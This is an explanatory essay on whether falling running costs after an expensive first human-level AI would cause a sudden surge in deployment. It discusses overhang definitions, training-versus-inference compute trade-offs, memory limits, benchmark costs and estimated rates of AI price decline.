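# Would falling running costs after an expensive first human-level AI cause a sudden surge in deployment?

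## What is a deployment overhang?

A deployment overhang is the potential use of an AI system that builds up while the system is expensive to run and that could be realized quickly once it becomes cheap. The concept mainly matters for forecasts about human-level AI, which here means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled professional. The first such system might cost more to run than the professional earns, in which case few people would use it. As its running cost fell, there would come a point when firms could run thousands of copies at a profit. AI and AI governance researchers disagree about whether that point would come as a shock or as one more step in a long and visible process.

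### Training, inference and instances

An AI model uses computing power, or compute, at two stages. In the first, training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which developers refine it with feedback. In the second stage, inference, the trained model is run to do work. The cost of inference can be stated per token (a fragment of text, often a short word), per task, or per hour of equivalent human work.

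A model's weights are a file that many machines can run at once. Each running copy is called an instance and works on its own task. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, while each instance needs only a few dozen. At 30 chips per instance, a cluster of 30,000 chips that has just finished a training run could switch to running 1,000 instances of the new model. Ord treats the number of copies as a key parameter because it affects how much a new model can do on the day it is ready.

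Epoch AI models output as g(T) × I, where T is the compute used for training and I is the compute available for inference. Doubling the inference compute for a given trained model doubles the number of instances and the output. The factor g(T) rises with training compute because a better-trained model gets more done with each unit of inference compute. Epoch AI estimates, with heavy hedging, that a model trained with ten times more compute can match the same performance using about a tenth of the inference compute. This trade-off holds only within a limited range, typically a few factors of ten.

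Developers can move along this trade-off in both directions. Distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one, adds training compute and reduces inference compute. Inference scaling does the reverse. It improves results by using more compute on each task, for example by letting a model reason at length before it answers, or by drawing many answers and keeping the best. A developer who reaches human-level performance mostly through inference scaling will have a system that can do the job but is expensive to run on every task.

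### From the costly period to cost parity

Suppose a laboratory builds a human-level AI system that does a software engineer's work for $1,000 an hour, while an engineer costs $100 an hour. During this costly period, almost nobody has a reason to use the system for ordinary work. The period ends at cost parity, when an AI system does a job for the same cost as a person. In this example, the price has to fall tenfold to reach parity. Once AI costs less than a person, employers gain by switching, and use spreads as far as hardware, regulation and habit allow.

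The relevant price throughout this sequence is the fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score or completes a given task. A rival model or a distilled successor that does the same work for $100 would end the costly period, even if the original system never became cheap.

Parity has no single date, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether AI costs more or less than the wages for that job when it can first do the job better than humans. If an hour of tax law and an hour of bookkeeping took the same compute, AI would reach parity with the lawyers first, because they are paid more per hour. Wages can also change. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute can perform all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge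 in the long run on the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. In that case, a fall in the price of AI would also lower the wages that employers compare it with.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines the cost of AI per deployment as the one-off training cost divided by the number of deployments, plus the running cost of each. A training cost of $1 billion adds $1 million to each of 1,000 deployments, but only $10,000 to each of 100,000. Wider use therefore makes AI cheaper on average without any technical improvement, and the paper predicts cascades of adoption as a result. But spreading the training cost over more deployments doesn't reduce the running cost, so a cascade cannot start while the running cost alone is higher than the human wage, as it would be for a costly first human-level AI.

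While the system is expensive to run, work accumulates that it could do but that nobody will buy at the current price. This backlog is a deployment overhang only if someone could clear it quickly after the price drops, which requires chips to run the instances on and customers able to use them. If either is missing, cheap human-level AI would still spread, but only as fast as people build data centres or reorganise offices.

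### Other overhangs

"Deployment overhang" has no settled meaning, and "overhang" alone is even less settled. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reported that researchers were using several definitions of "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang", and that friends disagreed about what "hardware overhang" means. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given state of the algorithms. Stein-Perlman recommends avoiding the term or defining it on every use.

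One person who replied listed seven things they had used the term for. Two of them are close to the subject here. One is the difference between the compute needed to build an advanced AI and the compute needed to run it. The other is the prospect that developers, once they reach some capability, will quickly find ways to run it with much less compute. Other items, such as the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough, have little to do with either.

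A deployment overhang is easily confused with a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. Once one such system exists, a large number probably do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in this context in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and remains rare. A deployment overhang could follow from that alternative. If better software later cuts the compute each instance needs, chips that could once run a few instances could run a great many, and something like a hardware overhang would appear after the first system instead of before it.

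Stein-Perlman suggests, as a standard definition, that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Scaling them up would produce a more capable model, whereas using up a deployment overhang would produce more copies of an existing ability.

The word "overhang" also comes up in debates about pausing AI development, where it refers to catch-up growth after the pause ends. In that case a rule causes the delay, rather than high running costs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this kind of overhang by how quickly leading laboratories could raise capabilities if they had permission, and its *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for precedents in other technologies.

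In the remaining sense, a deployment overhang is the lag between what AI can do and what people do with it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "deployment overhang" to mean that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was around 42 minutes, while the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's describes how long the task would take a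 human and its own describe how long the model ran. The users in that study already had the model and were paying for it. Trust and habit are more likely than price to have held them back, so a price cut would not necessarily close the gap.

*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) attributes several overhangs, including a capability overhang, to the speed at which models are improving, and concludes that slower improvement would shrink them. In the debate about pauses, the claim is that slower improvement might create an overhang. Both claims can be true because they use "overhang" for different gaps.

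Another reply to Stein-Perlman's post distinguishes compute overhangs that occur before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) from those that occur after it. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that someone could find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before training runs have grown to the largest attainable size. A post-AGI overhang is how much more capable a system could become on the same training compute once AI-aided research had found a better design. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected it to a gap in intelligence. A deployment overhang also comes after human-level AI, and the same algorithmic progress could contribute to it, but it concerns how many systems of a fixed ability people could afford to run, rather than how intelligent a system could be for a fixed amount of compute. From here on, "deployment overhang" is used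 only in this sense.

### Takeoff and its four quantities

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far greater capability or impact. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected more than a dozen ways of describing it. Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months or years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Tobias Baumann proposes tracking the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

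Baumann's measure suits the question of deployment best, because a human-level system that is too expensive to use would start the period Bostrom measures but hardly change the share Baumann measures.

A takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from earlier trends, without large jumps, and discontinuous if it breaks sharply from those trends. Barnett bases this definition on work by the AI forecaster Katja Grace, who measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, an advance equal to ten years of earlier progress is a ten-year discontinuity.

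A continuous takeoff can still be fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson models a takeoff without sudden leaps but still expects only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than one with sudden leaps, because AI at each stage already helps build the next.

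Much of the disagreement about whether human-level AI will arrive gradually or abruptly is easier to follow if one separates capability, price, the number of instances and the effect on the world. Each can change smoothly or abruptly, and they need not change together. A new model might be a leap in capability but too expensive to run more than a few hundred instances. Even if its price then fell steadily, the number of instances could jump if it became as cheap as human workers for many employers at about the same time. That jump might have a modest effect at first if the new AI workers had to wait for laboratory experiments or a manager's approval.

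The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a "fast takeoff" view in which AI's capabilities rise well before their physical effects appear. On that view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, with hardware and human researchers held fixed. Capability soars within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or even days. Cotra adds that AI's cognitive abilities might rise smoothly throughout, but that the graph of physical technology is a better guide to how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

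Anthropic's data contain a small present-day case of the opposite pattern, in which capability rises in steps as new models are released but use changes smoothly. The longest working stretches in Claude Code lengthened steadily across releases, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed alongside capability. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January as the number of users doubled, so it depends on who is using the product as well as what the product can do.

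There are two views on whether human-level AI would arrive more gradually if the first systems were expensive to run. One is that it would, because only a few instances would run at first, and their number would grow as the price fell. Governments, firms and safety researchers would then see human-level AI at work before it was common enough to transform the economy.

According to the other view, the costly period only postpones the jump in deployment, because demand and hardware build up while the price of running the AI is too high. Once that price falls below the cost of human labour, the number of instances would multiply faster than institutions could respond.

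## Why might the first human-level AI be scarce?

The idea of a costly period assumes that human-level AI will be expensive to run when it first appears. Many people who study AI risk have instead assumed that training is expensive, that running the finished model is cheap, and that a developer can deploy almost unlimited copies as soon as training ends. Either assumption could be right, depending on how the developer reaches human-level performance and on the job.

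### How many instances a training cluster can run

The case for abundance starts with the hardware needed to train the model, which can also run many instances of it. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 24,000 GPUs. One Nvidia H100, a leading GPU of that period, can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of this size when it handles many requests at once. Suppose an instance needs 40 tokens a second, several times faster than people read. One GPU then supports 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 instances, and the cluster supports 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million.

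Epoch AI estimates that frontier models need a few dozen GPUs per instance. At 30 GPUs per instance, the same cluster would run only 800 instances. This is far fewer than for Llama 3 70B because frontier models are larger and because 50 instances share a single GPU in the Llama calculation.

In this calculation, a larger model would not change the result much. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same data, takes ten times as much compute to train and to run. If the developer builds a cluster ten times larger to train it, that cluster can run as many instances of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old one. Developers usually train larger models on more data as well, which raises the compute for training but not for each generated token, so a cluster sized for training could run even more instances.

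If performance comes from pre-training, there might be no period when human-level AI is expensive to run. Ord expects that in that case the first human-level systems may well cost much less to run than human labour. Their developer could deploy them immediately at a large profit and spend that profit on compute to run more copies.

### The memory limit

The figure of 1.2 million assumes that the speed of the GPU's arithmetic sets the limit, but memory may set a lower one. All instances on a machine can share one set of weights, but each also needs its own key-value cache, a working record of the text it is processing that grows with the text's length. An AI that has spent a week on a software project might need a very large cache, far larger than an AI answering short questions would need.

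Suppose human-level AI requires 100 trillion weights, roughly the number of connections in a human brain. At one byte each, the weights take up 100 terabytes. If each instance also needs a cache one hundredth of that size, its one terabyte would fill the memory of 12 or 13 H100s, and a million instances would need more than 12 million GPUs. Meta's 24,000 GPUs could hold about 1,800 instances, although a developer able to train such a model would have a much larger cluster.

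Memory also affects how efficiently the chips work. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and an H100 can perform up to about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one number. Operators avoid wasting this capacity by running many instances together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Large caches leave room for fewer instances, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Training mostly avoids this problem because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time.

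Prices from 2024 suggest that large caches slowed generation only mildly at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic charged about three to five times as much for a token that a model wrote as for one that it read. If the slowdown had been severe, the gap would probably have been bigger, perhaps thirtyfold. But those prices reflected the average customer, who mostly sent short requests, so they are weak evidence about the cost of an AI worker that has to keep a whole project in its working memory.

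For that kind of work, the context can cost more than the output. Filling the 128,000-token context of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024, cost about $1.25 per request, while 1,000 tokens of output cost about 3 cents. An agent that reread its full context at every step would have spent nearly all its budget on reading. Providers have since introduced lower prices for context they store between requests. Even so, the memory objection gives a reason to expect AI to become cheap first in jobs that need little background knowledge of a particular project or employer, and to stay expensive longer in jobs that need a lot.

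### More computing for each task

Ord argues that the first human-level AI could be scarce because it might need a lot of compute for each task. Suppose a developer reaches human-level performance through inference scaling, and each task takes 100 times as much inference compute as it would with an equally capable model that gained its ability in pre-training. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks. In the Llama example, 1.2 million workers would become 12,000.

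Ord starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. Ord adds that one could also describe the reduction in copies as a loss of speed. Amodei puts current AI systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so systems 100 times slower would work at or below human speed. Either way, the amount of human-equivalent work the AI does each day falls equally.

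Each tenfold increase in inference compute may also raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times. Ord concludes that this would reduce the immediate impact of reaching any given level of performance, and that human-level systems might at first cost more than the equivalent human labour. Policymakers could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before AI transformed society.

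High running costs would protect against mass deployment better than against rare, dangerous uses. Ord points out that someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on only a few tasks. A high price per task would deter that person far less than it would deter an employer with a million tasks. Inference scaling would also let them get dangerous results from a wider range of models.

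Growth in hardware and efficiency could also make up for the extra computing. Ord estimates that leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4 to customers, counting both new chips and better algorithms. With that increase, a company could serve as many tasks as before even if each task took 100 times the compute. So scarcity depends on the compute needed per task growing faster than the supply of effective compute until human-level AI arrives.

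Finally, the argument depends on when developers use their inference compute. In Ord's scarcity scenario, they use it during deployment, each time a customer sets a task. They could instead use it during training, for example by having a model reason at length to produce better training data for its successor. The successor might then perform well without lengthy reasoning and be cheap to run from the start. Ord does not claim to know which use will dominate, and expects developers to do some of both.

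### Choosing between training and inference

Developers can influence whether the first human-level system is abundant or scarce, because training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. Besides distillation, they can make a model cheaper to run by overtraining it, which means training a fairly small model for longer than is most efficient for the training compute. They can also save training compute by having a model search through possible steps while it works, instead of training it to choose the right step immediately, but this makes the model more expensive to run.

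Epoch AI expresses the exchange rate between training and inference compute as a number, c. If a developer divides the training compute by x, it has to multiply the inference compute by x to the power c to get the same output. Epoch AI estimates that c is roughly 1, so a tenfold cut in training compute requires about ten times as much inference compute.

Ord cites earlier work by Epoch AI which found that using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times more pre-training compute. At that rate, a developer whose system needed a hundredfold increase in inference compute could avoid that increase by pre-training a new model with roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute. That would be a very large training run, but the industry has scaled up by similar factors before. This substitution has limits, because the gains from inference scaling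 often level off and a task will always need some inference compute, however much the model is trained.

Which route costs less depends on how much people will use the model. Ord approximates the total compute over a model's lifetime, leaving out post-training, as

C ≈ ND + dNI,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions that users ask, and I the number of tokens the model generates per question. His rough values for a model at the level of GPT-4 are a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer.

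Suppose the developer can reach human level by multiplying either I or pre-training compute by 100. Developers usually do the latter by multiplying both N and D by ten, which also means each generated token takes ten times as much compute. The table uses Ord's formula to calculate the total compute for each option, in multiples of the original pre-training run.

| Questions answered | Original model | 100 times more inference | 100 times more pre-training |
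|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 101 | 110 |
| 100 billion | 11 | 1,001 | 200 |

Inference scaling takes about a ninth as much compute as larger-scale pre-training for a billion questions, but five times as much for 100 billion. For a single question, Ord calculates that the model could generate trillions of tokens before the compute used became noticeable next to that used for training.

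The first human-level AI will probably be expensive to run. A developer that wants to show that AI can do a job, or to use it on a few valuable problems, can apply inference scaling to a model it already has instead of waiting for a larger training run. Once it expects billions of paying uses, though, it has a strong incentive to spend more on training to reduce the running cost. According to Ord, commercial frontier systems already tend to use more compute in deployment than in training, so this incentive probably already exists.

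### What recent systems have cost

Actual prices give some support to both cases, although a price can be far above the cost of running the model. In 2021 OpenAI charged 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3, or $1.20 for an hour of text at a reading speed of 250 words a minute. GPT-3 needed about 500 billion operations per word, and hardware that could perform 100 trillion operations a second rented for less than $1 an hour. At full capacity, that hardware would have produced the hour of text for about 2 cents. If a forecast had multiplied GPT-3's price by 1,000 to allow for a much larger model, the result would have been $60 for 750 words, as much as a good human writer charges, but a large part of that would have been markup and unused capacity.

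The best-known AI system to have cost more than people is a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so the higher score cost about 900 times as much as human work.

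o3's cost in dollars is uncertain because OpenAI had not published a price for it. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,400 a puzzle for the expensive setting. Its estimate rose to as much as $30,000 when it switched to the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, Sherwood News reported. The current figure of $4,560 uses the later price of o3-pro. On any of these estimates, o3 was far more expensive than a person, and ARC Prize correctly predicted that the cost would fall quickly. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, according to an ARC Prize note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. After this fall of about 390-fold, the price was still more than double what ARC Prize had paid people.

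There are similar cases among current models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, covers a harder test of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098. With software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. The part of the test that ARC Prize used contains 55 games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*, so the runs cost about $475 and $342 a game. A person paid $100 an hour would need almost three and a half hours per game to cost as much as the cheaper run.

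The same test also shows that more reasoning at each step can lower the cost of a whole task instead of raising it. With the standard software, Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 at maximum effort. At maximum effort it planned better and finished the games in fewer moves, so it made fewer calls to the model.

Theoretical physics provides the clearest evidence against a costly period. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. One problem requires the solver to adapt a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four and solve the resulting equations numerically. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days before modern AI agents.

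GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem attempted. At $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day would cost $800, more than 300 times as much. Inference scaling of the size Ord discusses would not have closed this gap. If Astra had needed 100 times as much computing, each problem would have cost $233, still less than a third of the expert's pay.

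The other models in the study show that greater ability doesn't always require more inference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, used 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 27 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 at about twice Astra's total cost. Tokens are only a rough measure of compute, since a larger model uses more compute per token. Still, the most capable model used the fewest tokens to reach its answers, as one would expect if much of its advantage came from training.

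### Different jobs, different costly periods

AI can already do some theoretical physics calculations for much less than a physicist would cost, but it cannot yet do a physicist's whole job. Chandra and colleagues chose well-defined problems that could be solved with known techniques and whose answers they could check. A theoretical physicist also has to construct theories, decide which questions are worth asking, and turn those questions into calculations. In the team's experience, current agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard.

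The parts of a job that AI cannot yet do may be much more expensive to automate than the parts it can. *TheoPhysEval* anticipates that more advanced physics problems will require greater resources. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test in which models translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, offers some evidence on how cost rises near the limit of what models can do. Nine models attempted 341 tasks at a total cost of $125,606, and 61.8% of the money went on failed attempts. Together, the nine models spent about $540 per success on the 66 tasks that only one model solved, compared with about $37 per success on tasks that two or more models solved.

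Part of this difference is unavoidable, because eight of the nine attempts at each of those 66 tasks failed by definition. But each attempt also cost about twice as much on average, at $60 compared with $31. An employer who doesn't know in advance which model will succeed has to pay for the failures too. When AI first becomes able to do a job, much of the work is likely to be near the limit of its ability, so the first successes may be expensive even if the model's price per token is low.

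AI will therefore probably reach human level and cost parity job by job, and often task by task within a job. For physics calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*, the period when AI matched humans but cost more may have been too short to notice, or may never have existed. For ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it lasted at least a year, and it could last longer for jobs that depend on months of accumulated context. If prices fell tenfold each year, a job that AI could first do at ten times the human wage would reach parity after one year, and a job that started at 1,000 times the wage would take three.

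The effects of cheap AI would be more gradual if jobs reached parity at different times. But many jobs could reach parity at nearly the same time if they depend on the same improvement, such as a cheaper way to store a long working context.

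## How fast, and how smoothly, does the price fall?

The length of the costly period depends on how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. Researchers' estimates for recent AI systems range from about 40% a year to 92% (13-fold), which includes a tenfold (90%) yearly fall. Much of the difference comes from what they chose to measure, and some of the estimates are of little use for predicting when AI would reach cost parity.

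### The price of a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for Epoch AI, measures the fixed-performance price on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, it finds the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023, whether with a new model or with an existing one that reasons for less time. On average the price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

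*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, whereas at the average rate it would have fallen about 40-fold.

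Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. At that point the decline is 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

If this pattern holds, the price would fall fastest at the start of the costly period. Suppose the first system costs ten times as much as a person, and the quarterly price decline slows evenly from 66% to 32% over two years. The system would then match the human cost after about seven months, compared with eleven months if the price fell at a steady rate of 13-fold a year. For a system that starts at 1,000 times the human cost, the faster early decline makes little difference, and matching the human cost takes a little under three years either way. A moderately expensive first system would therefore leave less time to prepare than the average rate suggests.

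Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The premium can be large, as in the GPT-3 example above, where the price was about 60 times the minimum hardware cost. If a company accepts a smaller margin, more customers can afford its system, but existing hardware can run more instances only if each task needs less computing.

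### Why other estimates are lower

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time. They then estimated the trend using only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition.

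On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the price fell 4.7-fold a year. This benchmark is the closest of the three to a professional's job, but it has the weakest data. The estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold annual fall.

These results are closer to Roodman's than they look from the headline rates. The interval for AIME, from 5- to 26-fold, includes Roodman's whole range for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell fastest for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, at 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models had reached the highest scores most recently, so this fits Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest at first.

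An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of whole benchmark runs instead of the price per token. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per answer, because it generates many more tokens.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates a much slower fall. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into a single measure of capability and estimated how the posted price per token changed for models of equal capability. The price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable choices about measurement error and which benchmarks to trust gave central estimates between 29% and 59%.

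Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that a cost-conscious buyer would never choose, while Roodman follows the cheapest option. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability, which is closer to Roodman's measure. That price fell by 37% a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% a year for models above the 75th percentile. These rates are still far below Roodman's, but they exclude any saving from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task.

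The measured rate of decline also depends on the period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million input tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, a fall of about fourfold a year without adjusting for better models. Zhu's 40% figure is based on the 18 months from January 2025, when the average posted price rose slightly. The whole quality-adjusted decline in that period came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

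Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study. Zhu acknowledges that this is too little data to test Epoch AI's result.

How long the costly period lasts depends heavily on the estimate. The table shows how long a system would take to reach parity if each rate stayed constant.

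| Annual fall in price | Starting at 10 times human cost | Starting at 100 times human cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.7-fold, or 40% (Zhu) | 4.5 years | 9 years |

Roodman's and Gundlach's figures are the better guide here, because an employer comparing AI with a worker would look for the cheapest adequate model and pay for finished tasks. Zhu's index is designed to adjust official price statistics, which have to cover the whole market.

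### Rising prices at the frontier

The best available score has tended to become more expensive, even as any given score gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. If that trend continued until human-level AI, the first such system would be expensive to run at first, then quickly get cheaper.

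Releases in 2026 only partly support this trend. In September OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines its tests of models into an Intelligence Index, found that GPT-6 Astra matched its closest rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra and cost 20% less per token.

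### Where the savings come from

Ord argues that inference costs are a lasting burden because, unlike training costs, they recur with every use. Jean-Stanislas Denain replies in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the burden may be real at first but is unlikely to last, because developers have several ways to make the same capability cheaper.

One way to cut running costs is to use a smaller model. Once a frontier model can write out good reasoning, developers can distil that reasoning into a smaller model. Better serving software also reduces the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods compress the key-value cache or restrict attention to part of a long context.

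Models can also learn to reason more briefly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

Shorter reasoning does not explain every improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared successive models on seven benchmarks and found that, at large budgets, newer models did better mainly because they could solve more problems and solve them more reliably. They did not consistently use tokens more efficiently. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol used 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task.

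Cheaper caching probably contributed to that saving. With GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI halved the price of cached input, or stored context, to $0.10 per million tokens (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*). The cut matters most for agents that reread a long project history at every step.

Cheaper chips contribute less to the fall in price than better algorithms do. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given performance falls by 30% a year. To separate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which hosts have little room to mark up because anyone can download and host them. The price of a given score on these models fell about 4.6-fold a year, or about 3.2-fold after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2-fold figure but warns that it comes from two benchmarks and a small number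 of open models over a short period.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest of the decline to competition. When they included proprietary models, the price fell 1.15 times as fast as for open models alone on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. Competition can put pressure on prices very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol eight days later. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Sol one point behind Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. Sol came too soon to have been a response to Fable 5, but Anthropic would have had to justify any premium for that level of performance against a much cheaper alternative almost immediately.

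### Price and cost

Posted prices can change for reasons unrelated to the computing a task needs. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, listed the prices of competing models in September 2026. DeepSeek charged twice as much for the same model at peak hours as off-peak. Google's price for two of its Gemini Flash models was due to double on January 1, 2027. OpenAI credited its own price cuts of half or more to better inference and caching, and told Franzen that they were permanent.

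Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. This could distort the estimates only if the subsidy grew relative to costs. If a company always charged half its costs, its prices would fall at the same rate as its costs. If costs had stayed flat, a 13-fold price fall two years in a row, or 169-fold in total, would mean that a company that had once charged its full costs now charged less than 1% of them. Subsidy could plausibly explain a twofold or fivefold fall, but hardly one that large.

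Energy use is a physical measure of running costs that doesn't depend on companies' pricing. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, better software and smaller models as ways to reduce energy use, whereas competition that reduces profit margins lowers only the price.

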